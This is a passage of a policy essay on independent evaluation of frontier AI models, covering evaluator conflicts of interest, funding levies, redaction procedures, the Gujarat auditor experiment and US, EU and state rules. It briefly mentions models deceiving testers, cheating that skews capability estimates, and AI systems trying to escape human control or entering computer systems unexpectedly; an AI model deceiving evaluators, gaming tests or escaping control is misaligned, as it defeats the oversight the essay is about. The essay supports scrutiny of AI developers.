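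The ban on results about internal-only models is the hardest to defend as a way of containing capabilities. Rivals might learn something from hearing that an unreleased model has a new ability, but OpenAI could redact that. A bare statement that the model deceived its testers in 3% of attempts, for example, would not help anyone build or misuse it, and outsiders have few other ways to learn about such a model. Under Transluce's terms, the board's Safety and Security Committee will see such a finding, so OpenAI's managers can't keep it to themselves, but Transluce can't tell the public that the problem exists.

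## How can reviewers stay independent of the companies they review?

Keeping a model's capabilities from spreading means giving only a few reviewers access, and whoever chooses those reviewers gains influence over them. At present, the developer usually chooses. Restricting access can therefore weaken scrutiny even when every reviewer is honest and nobody leaks anything.

A reviewer who is paid by the developer may risk losing the next contract by writing a harsh report. One who takes no fee may still need the developer's permission to examine its next model. Some reviewers may hope for a job at the company. If the developer controls publication, even a reviewer who wants nothing from it can't tell the public what they found. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. METR takes no fees from AI companies, for example, but it can't study an unreleased model unless a company gives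 it access.

Wanting to be invited back can affect what reviewers write. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they also said that concern about deterring developers from calling in evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Their caution may have been sensible, since a report that ended such invitations could leave the public knowing less, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter.

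Anthropic's rules create a similar incentive. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, though Anthropic can redact reports from the upper two. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic may want to see whether SecureBio handles secrets carefully, but SecureBio knows that the company it is reviewing will decide whether to expand its access and rights.

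### AEF-1 and the open letter

Evaluators have tried to set their own terms. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a researcher's critical essay, quotes the main clauses on independence. The developer must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in it. It must also state whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor.

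AEF-1 also covers working conditions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, under the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to SecureBio's disclosure about its evaluation of OpenAI's Astra, OpenAI agreed to five business days, and SecureBio narrowed its work to fit but got only four. The standard let readers see how short the review was, but it did not get SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that only legal mandates would change this.

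AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) calls for every frontier company to host embedded evaluators under five conditions.

No frontier company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control, and should disclose and reduce other conflicts of interest. Under these rules, a company could pay an evaluator a fixed fee, but Accenture would not qualify to evaluate Anthropic because the two do other business together.

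Each company should also bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff. This would make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly reviewer, but more outsiders would learn its secrets.

The signatories want evaluators to publicly disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. They want redactions to have a time limit and to protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. By including intellectual property, they accept some redactions that serve a company's business rather than the public.

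Evaluators also need protection from retaliation when they reach unflattering conclusions. The letter mentions lawsuits and loss of funding. It does not mention that a company can decline to invite the evaluator back, which is probably the easiest way to retaliate.

Finally, evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, but excluding customers' and other third parties' sensitive data. Many of the signatories run evaluation organisations, so the letter is partly a negotiating position. The letter isn't binding, and the signatories want someone to codify and enforce such conditions.

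### How independent are today's evaluators?

Bak-Coleman's main objection to AEF-1 is that its question about employment covers only the present. An evaluator may have left the developer last month, or be discussing a job there, and still truthfully answer "no". Scientific journals usually cover a longer period; *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman reports that one member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR was assessing the company. His source is METR's own public disclosures, but AEF-1's question did not require METR to mention the talks.

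Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. He also argues that the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, can't deal with the pressure created by wanting future access, and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

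Bak-Coleman's earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up evaluation organisations, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that assessed oil companies. Donors may have moved their stakes into charitable funds, and former employees may have sold their shares, but he considers the structure more important than any one person's motives.

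Little has been published in reply. Bak-Coleman says that people involved in the Forum responded to his first essay by sending him AEF-1, which became the subject of his second. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, gave a more practical reply, telling NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, so a rule that excluded everyone with a former colleague at a developer might leave nobody able to do the work.

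METR is an important case because both Anthropic and OpenAI rely on it. It takes no fees from AI companies and no payment from their employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. However, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the companies give METR access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR has acknowledged that such benefits "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It has also disclosed that it works in a building that hosts some AI companies' staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of those companies.

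SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a disqualifying conflict, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under similar rules. Gyges also says METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Those last two points would hold even if nobody at METR knew anyone at Anthropic. The social ties are harder to weigh. Neither they nor the cases Bak-Coleman lists show that anyone softened a finding, and METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR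 published the review in November 2026, the month Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. One disagreement does not establish independence, but it is some evidence against the view that METR can't contradict Anthropic.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy offers a better test than a yes-or-no question about employment. Staff fully describe each potential conflict and what the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the description would trust the assessment materially less. METR answers this question itself, which is a weakness. An outside body could answer it instead, and could bar anyone discussing a job with a developer from reviewing that developer's models. Losing one person for one review would be a much smaller loss than excluding everyone who has ever worked at an AI company.

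### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Arguments about AI evaluators' motives are hard to settle, but researchers have measured how much payment and selection affect auditors in other fields. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, a scheme set up by a court in 1996 requires certain polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor.

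Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the old system. For the rest, they changed several things at once:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
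2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these re-checks more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine solids in smoke, but re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as they would if auditors were making up passing figures. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

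The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, a modest amount relative to how much plants differ. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. The regulator could order a plant to close, so an honest report put a heavy polluter at risk. The reports would probably have had less effect if nobody had the power to act on them.

The experiment is strong evidence that the whole package worked. It didn't measure the separate effects of random assignment, the central pool and the re-checks, so a policymaker who copied only the pool might see a much smaller effect.

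Some of this applies to AI. Reviewers of AI models also have careers and budgets, and a company that chooses and pays them has the same reason to prefer lenient ones. Re-checking only some of the results also deters cheating. If someone re-checks one result in five at random, a reviewer who falsifies a single result has an 80% chance of escaping detection, but one who falsifies ten has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰).

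But smoke is easier to re-check than AI risk, because anyone with the right instrument can measure it again and compare it with a legal limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. If reviewers earned more for agreeing with a re-check, they might learn to write what they expected the re-checker to write, and a reviewer who alone had spotted a real danger would be paid less.

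Re-checks in AI should therefore focus on questions with a definite answer. A second team can rerun the code, grade a sample of transcripts without knowing the original grades, and check whether the report leaves out an unfavourable test. The second team should not penalise the first for reaching a different overall judgement about risk.

Random assignment also requires enough qualified reviewers. Gujarat had enough auditors to share among hundreds of plants, but there may be only a handful of teams qualified to review biological risk at a frontier company, and some may already work for a rival. An appointing body could still choose among them, perhaps at random, and the developer would at least not know in advance which team was coming.

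### Who should pay, and who should choose?

The party that pays a reviewer can be different from the one that chooses them, though discussions of independence often treat the two as the same. The table shows the usual combinations.

| Source of money | Who usually chooses the reviewer | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | The developer | Work can start at once | A harsh reviewer may lose the client |
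| Philanthropy | The developer, by deciding whom to admit | No fee to lose | Donors may have stakes in AI companies, or stop giving |
| Levy on all large developers | The fund that collects it | No single developer can cut off the money | The industry may gain influence over the fund |
| Government | A public agency | Taxpayers' money, staff with security clearance | Political pressure, and reviews the public may never see |

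Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet it pays Accenture, citing the urgency of the work. A firm as large as Accenture may not need the fee, but it has other business with Anthropic to protect, much as Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had millions in consulting fees from Enron to protect.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a levy under which each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. The plan also includes eligibility rules, a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

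This is the closest of the four to the Gujarat experiment, because the company under review neither chooses its reviewers nor pays them directly. But Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should start the fund and that the nonprofit should take advice from industry. All the developers share an interest in mild reviews, so they should have no say over individual appointments. The levy should also be compulsory, so that no company can threaten to leave after a bad report.

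Koivula and Tlaie would also replace an assessor who has worked with one company for a set period, as UK rules require for auditors of listed companies. This prevents cosy relationships but conflicts with containment, because more people learn the developer's secrets. Suppose six people review a developer each year and each has a 0.5% chance of causing a serious leak. If the same six stay for five years, the chance of at least one leak is about 3%. If six new people arrive every year, the total rises to 30 people and the chance to about 14%. Replacing one or two members at a time would bring in fresh judgement with fewer extra people.

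Philanthropy now funds much of the work. Koivula and Tlaie call this funding unpredictable and too small, but METR's $71 million in commitments is more than their levy would have raised from any one company in a year. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. A levy would not quickly solve this hiring problem, though steady funding might persuade more people to train for the job.

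Reviewers paid with public money don't depend on developers for their income, but the government could then review models in secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a US framework for reviewing models before release, with criteria that the White House intended to keep secret. De Mooy proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the testing methods classified, as the government has long done with export controls. Developers and the public would then know when a review is due, but they would still have to trust the government about what it found.

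On this evidence, the best arrangement is probably a compulsory levy with an appointing body that neither the companies nor a single minister controls. The developer could reject a reviewer for a stated security reason, but the appointing body would pick the replacement. Until a law sets this up, philanthropy with full disclosure is a better stopgap than a fee, although the developer still decides who gets access.

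### What may a company remove from a report?

Even an independent reviewer can't inform the public if the company deletes the evidence. Some deletions are necessary for containment, but UK AISI has said that what evaluators should share is an open question. Cotra argues that evidence about risk should be public, because the science is too young for anyone to rely on reviewers' unexplained judgements.

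A passage can be embarrassing as well as dangerous or valuable to a rival, and the table separates the three.

| | Information hazard | Trade secret | Embarrassing finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Steps that defeat a safeguard | Computing power used in a training run | Managers ignored a warning for two weeks |
| Test | Would it help someone cause harm? | Would it mainly help a rival with its own chips and staff? | Would it only make readers think worse of the company? |
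| What the public should get | The conclusion and how serious it is | A range or a rough description | The finding, with the company's reply |
| How long the removal should last | Until publication is safe | A fixed period, such as a year | The company may not remove it |

Someone has to apply these tests, and it should not be the company alone. A workable procedure, with illustrative time limits, could run like this:

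1. The reviewers send the complete report to the company and, on the same day, to a body with security clearance that the company does not control.
2. Within ten working days, the company marks what it wants removed. For each passage it gives one of the permitted reasons and says who could use the information.
3. The reviewers try to rewrite the passage first, for example by giving a range instead of a figure.
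4. The cleared body settles any disagreement after reading the original.
5. The reviewers publish the report with a note on what they removed, for which reason, whether it matters to each conclusion, and whether they agree with the removal.
6. Passages removed as trade secrets become public on a set date unless the company makes a new case.

Some safeguards for reviewers' independence already exist. Four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public one but had no editorial control. METR then stated publicly that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers know whether the redactions should worry them. Under its current terms with Anthropic, METR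 can also publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information. But no one has the power to overrule a company.

Anthropic's report on its own research in August 2026 shows how the tests would apply. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

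The public version should include the uncertainty, which would hardly have helped a competitor and would have told the public how close the company was to a figure it had treated as important. There is a stronger case for withholding the methods behind the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's redactions to METR's later assessment in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

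That argument may be correct, but it would justify keeping almost any useful research secret, and it always favours the company making it. Under the procedure above, the cleared body would treat the methods as trade secrets until a set date, unless Anthropic showed that disclosing them would cause harm beyond faster competition.

Companies can also avoid the rules on redaction by leaving evidence out from the start. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, there were no specific redactions to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details. The public note should therefore list important evidence left out of the report as well as deleted passages. However, METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic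 in October 2026* (2026) that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. In such cases, the reviewers can say only that something important is missing, and the cleared body has to confirm that it should be left out.

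## What can governments require and see?

Only a state can give a body the legal power to overrule a company's redactions. METR needs a developer's invitation to examine a model, but with the right law, a regulator can demand access, fine a developer that refuses, and order it to stop using the model.

Governments also know things that private reviewers don't. US law classifies much information about nuclear weapon design, so a tester without a security clearance cannot lawfully check whether a model's answer on the subject is right. An intelligence agency may know which groups are trying to make a biological weapon and where they get stuck, so it could tell testers what kind of help would be most dangerous. Governments also have cleared staff, guarded buildings and isolated networks already in place, so their testers can handle dangerous answers.

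### Testing by agreement

The UK's AISI is part of a government department but is not a regulator. It can't demand access to a model or block a release, so developers decide whether to give it access and for how long. It publishes some of its results and withholds details that could help an attacker.

The US counterpart works in a similar way. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the center since 2024, renegotiated their agreements. Every major US frontier developer was then taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

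The agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, experts from other agencies can join, and the work can take place in classified settings. By May, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The announcement mentions no minimum number of days, no access to a model's internals, and no duty to publish. The results are expected to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can ignore a bad result.

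The center stopped publishing its assessments a few weeks later. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June, citing unnamed people, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop while they carried out a new presidential order. They also had it remove the May announcement. CAISI continued to test models and share the results inside the government.

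### The White House order

The order concerned is in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). President Trump signed it on 2 June and gave several agencies 60 days to set up a procedure for testing models before release. It works like this:

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
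2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They are meant to use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

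All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence for new models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, notes that a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14.

Government testers must follow fairly detailed containment rules, which cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use of the model. The scrutiny is narrower, because the order's tests measure only hacking. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify under the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

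The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the measurements it would use, or the date when companies would start. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unreleased some weeks later. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models, if any, the government has examined under it.

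### The September accord

At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed an agreement that relies on auditors the companies hire themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities through strong internal controls, set up teams to do so, work with independent outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee those teams.

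The promises had no dates until officials met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines the White House then announced. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will check that its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a board committee should meet to review whether the company is keeping the accord.

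A company could meet every one of these dates without giving its auditor access to an unreleased model. The published milestones don't specify what the auditor may see, who chooses the auditor, or whether anyone outside the company reads the report, and they set no penalty for missing them.

### What the laws require

The European Union, California and New York have binding laws on frontier models. The EU column below combines the AI Act with its voluntary Code of Practice.

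| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as California |
| Dates | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
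| Does it require outside review? | Under the Code, usually; the Commission can also order its own | No | No |
| Access it guarantees | "Appropriate" access under the Code; the Commission can demand the model and its source code | None | None |
| Sensitive findings | Officials must protect trade secrets; companies publish summaries | Companies may redact, but must explain why and keep the original for five years | Companies may redact |
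| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU comes closest to requiring outside review. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or the company searched early (for instance, through a public call open for 20 business days) and found nobody suitable. Since few teams are qualified, the second exception could apply often. The company also picks the evaluators, so the problems of selection and payment remain. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 and has to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

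The European Commission's own powers avoid the problem of selection. It can evaluate a model if it cannot judge compliance from the company's documents, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint outside experts, who must be independent of every AI developer. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, and can afterwards require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

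This is the strongest power over access in any of these laws, but the Commission doesn't have to use it. It also helps more with released models than with unreleased ones, because the Act's duties mainly concern models on the EU market. The Commission may never have authority over a model that a Californian company keeps for its own staff.

California relies on disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers its use of outside assessors and, each time it releases a new frontier model, report how much they were involved. A developer that used no outside assessors can apparently comply by saying so. The law is more useful for unreleased models, because large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The state can't easily check the summary, since SB 53 gives it no right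 to test the model.

New York's amended law largely follows California's, but allows 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. Illinois also has a frontier safety statute, SB 315, and the sponsors of a federal bill want to override all three.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the reviewers of AI models. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits. This would give developers a reason to accept review without requiring it, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with a state agency, where people could report auditors' misconduct. Neither approach by itself guarantees auditors access to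 frontier models.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further than any of the state laws in the table. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would sort developers into two main tiers based on revenue and spending over the previous three years.

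| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside review | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework | Also continuous assessment of whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, with reports at least every six months |
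| Who reviews | A competent auditor that the developer hires | A body that the developer hires from those the government has licensed |
| Who sees the report | The developer, which must publish a redacted copy within 30 days | The developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |

Both kinds of reviewer would have a right to timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. Under such a rule, the approved-employee list in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI would be hard to defend if Apollo could show that it needed to speak to someone not on the list. The developer could still make auditors work on its premises and restrict their notes and copies. The developer's security rules for licensed bodies would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and the licensed body would have to describe any important limit on its access in the report.

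The developer would still choose and pay its reviewer. The bill bars payment that depends on the result of an audit, and it bars either side from holding a financial interest in the other. A reviewer could also lose its licence if it approved safeguards that later proved inadequate, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This would give reviewers a reason to report faults, which auditors in Gujarat lacked under the old system. But catastrophes are rare, and a lenient reviewer might keep its licence for many years before anything exposed it.

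The bill does not require outside review of each model before release. When a developer released a new model, it would have to publish a report stating the extent of any outside assessment, but the yearly audit might have taken place months earlier. The continuous assessment would cover internal use, so a licensed reviewer should at least be able to learn about an unreleased model.

The standard for that assessment is also loose. Safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very profitable model that created a small chance of a mass-casualty attack might pass, even if the people at risk received few of the benefits.

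Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to a model's weights. The Mythos incident might not have counted as such access, because the group reportedly used a model that stayed on someone else's machines. The definition would need to include access through stolen or shared logins to cover it.

The redaction rules are not fully consistent. A developer could remove trade secrets, details of its safeguards, and information that threatened public safety or national security. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to the compliance audit with those redactions, but another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication. Congress would need to settle which clause applies to audits, because a regulator can't judge whether a redaction was justified without reading the removed text.

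The bill would also let the government act on a reviewer's findings. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a licensed reviewer that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on preliminary evidence, or up to 90 days on a written finding, and could renew the suspension only with a new finding. Fines would be up to $10 million a day for violating a suspension and up to $1 million a day for ordinary violations. A full year of ordinary violations would therefore cost at most $365 million, which is less than 1% of yearly revenue for a company that brings in $40 billion. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be about $1.2 billion.

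In exchange, states could no longer add their own requirements for frontier developers on transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Whether this would strengthen scrutiny depends on federal enforcement, since states couldn't add new rules if the federal office proved weak.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and no action since the bill was introduced and referred to two committees on 23 July. Its main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A senior OpenAI executive has endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

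### Can a government tester be trusted?

The US center's most obvious problem is money. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. METR raised commitments worth seven times the US center's annual budget in six months. The center also had no permanent head in November. The White House forced out one director within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

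A government can partly make up for a small testing office by lending it staff, as the May agreements allow. It could also use institutions that already have secure buildings and specialists with security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess frontier models as third parties. These centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money.

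The same proposal also criticizes the June order for having the NSA's director both help set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the classified tests contain a mistake, nobody outside that small group could notice. The proposal would address this by having the research centers do the assessment while cleared agencies keep the final decision.

Capture by industry is harder to rule out. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, though it may only prefer familiar testers to an unfamiliar intelligence agency. But a tester has reasons not to upset a few companies if its access depends on agreements with them and they help defend its budget. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports a broader warning from Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal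 AI policy. A legal right of access would remove one source of the tester's dependence, because a company could no longer punish a harsh report by withholding its next model.

Politicians can also influence a tester. Collin Burns, the director whom the White House removed in April, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. He had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job, but Tom's Hardware notes that officials worried about his ties to the company, which was in a dispute with the administration. It is reasonable to keep a tester's director independent of the companies, but more worrying if one company's quarrel with the president can determine who tests everyone's models.

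The center has since moved closer to the White House. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of its senior officials would transfer there. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear someone could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. The administration also has its own reason to dislike bad news about American models, because US leadership in AI is one of its central aims.

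Others reply that being close to the president could give the center more influence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, because its reports have no effect if decision-makers don't read them. But the center could have influence and still control its conclusions. A law could give its director a fixed term and let the White House read but not edit each assessment. The center still lacks permanent legal standing. A bill from the House Science Committee would have the Commerce Secretary establish a similar body by statute. That would make the body permanent, but it would not be independent without such protections.

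Government testers may also want to use what they test. The NSA defends American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. If a model finds unknown flaws in widely used software during a 30-day test, the agency may prefer to keep some of them for spying instead of telling the manufacturer. No public evidence shows that this has happened under the June order, and the framework's secrecy would make it hard to find out.

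The same order creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and the US government's formal procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose predates the current AI models. An intelligence agency could also buy access to a model, so refusing to let it run tests wouldn't keep the capability from it for long. These points reduce the worry but don't remove it, because the people who decide whether to disclose a flaw may belong to the agencies that want to exploit it. A civilian body could run the tests and give the intelligence agencies only the results they need for defence. If the model stayed on the developer's machines, the developer could check its logs to see whether testers had used the model for anything else, but it would lose that check if the tests ran in a classified facility.

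### What secret review gives the public

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a US legal institute, objects that nobody is publicly explaining decisions about model safety, despite their great consequences for the public. Even if a secret review were perfect, people outside the government would have only the government's word that it had taken place. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports.

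A government has good reason to keep some of its tests secret. A public list of hacking exercises would show what the government thinks an attacker needs, and a developer could train its model on them. A detailed report on how a model broke into a simulated network could help someone repeat the attack on a real one. These are reasons to hide the exercises and the model's answers. They don't apply to the number of models tested, the length of each test, which version the developer supplied, or whether the developer delayed a release as a result, because those facts wouldn't help anyone attack a computer.

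A congressional committee with security clearance could read the full reports and confirm that the published figures are accurate. The public would still have to trust the committee, but since it includes the president's opponents, that would be a modest improvement on trusting the agency that ran the tests. It would also add almost no risk of spreading the models' capabilities.

### Review by a rival state

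Secrecy is hardest to manage between countries. China may want assurance that an American model can't escape its developer's control or help terrorists, and the United States may want the same about a Chinese one. But each is also among the countries the other most wants to keep from getting its model weights and methods. Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed that AI needs safety measures, according to iDNES.cz, but admitting each other's inspectors would require much more than that.

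Even US allies can't count on access. The US export order in June cut the EU's cybersecurity agency off from Mythos. If the Commission used its power to demand a model covered by a similar order, the developer might be unable to obey both governments.

Openness also makes the exchange uneven. American and British testers can download Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and examine them fully without anyone's permission, while China can at best test the public versions of closed American models as a customer would, with safeguards in place. Such testing would show how easily a user can get dangerous help from the product, without revealing anything that customers can't already access. It would not provide reliable evidence about unreleased models.

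A deeper test could leak secrets in both directions. If Chinese experts wrote questions about biological weapons, the questions might reveal what their government knows. If an American model answered them well, the score alone would show a rival that the ability is achievable. An inspector who checked whether the weights were secure would also learn how to steal them.

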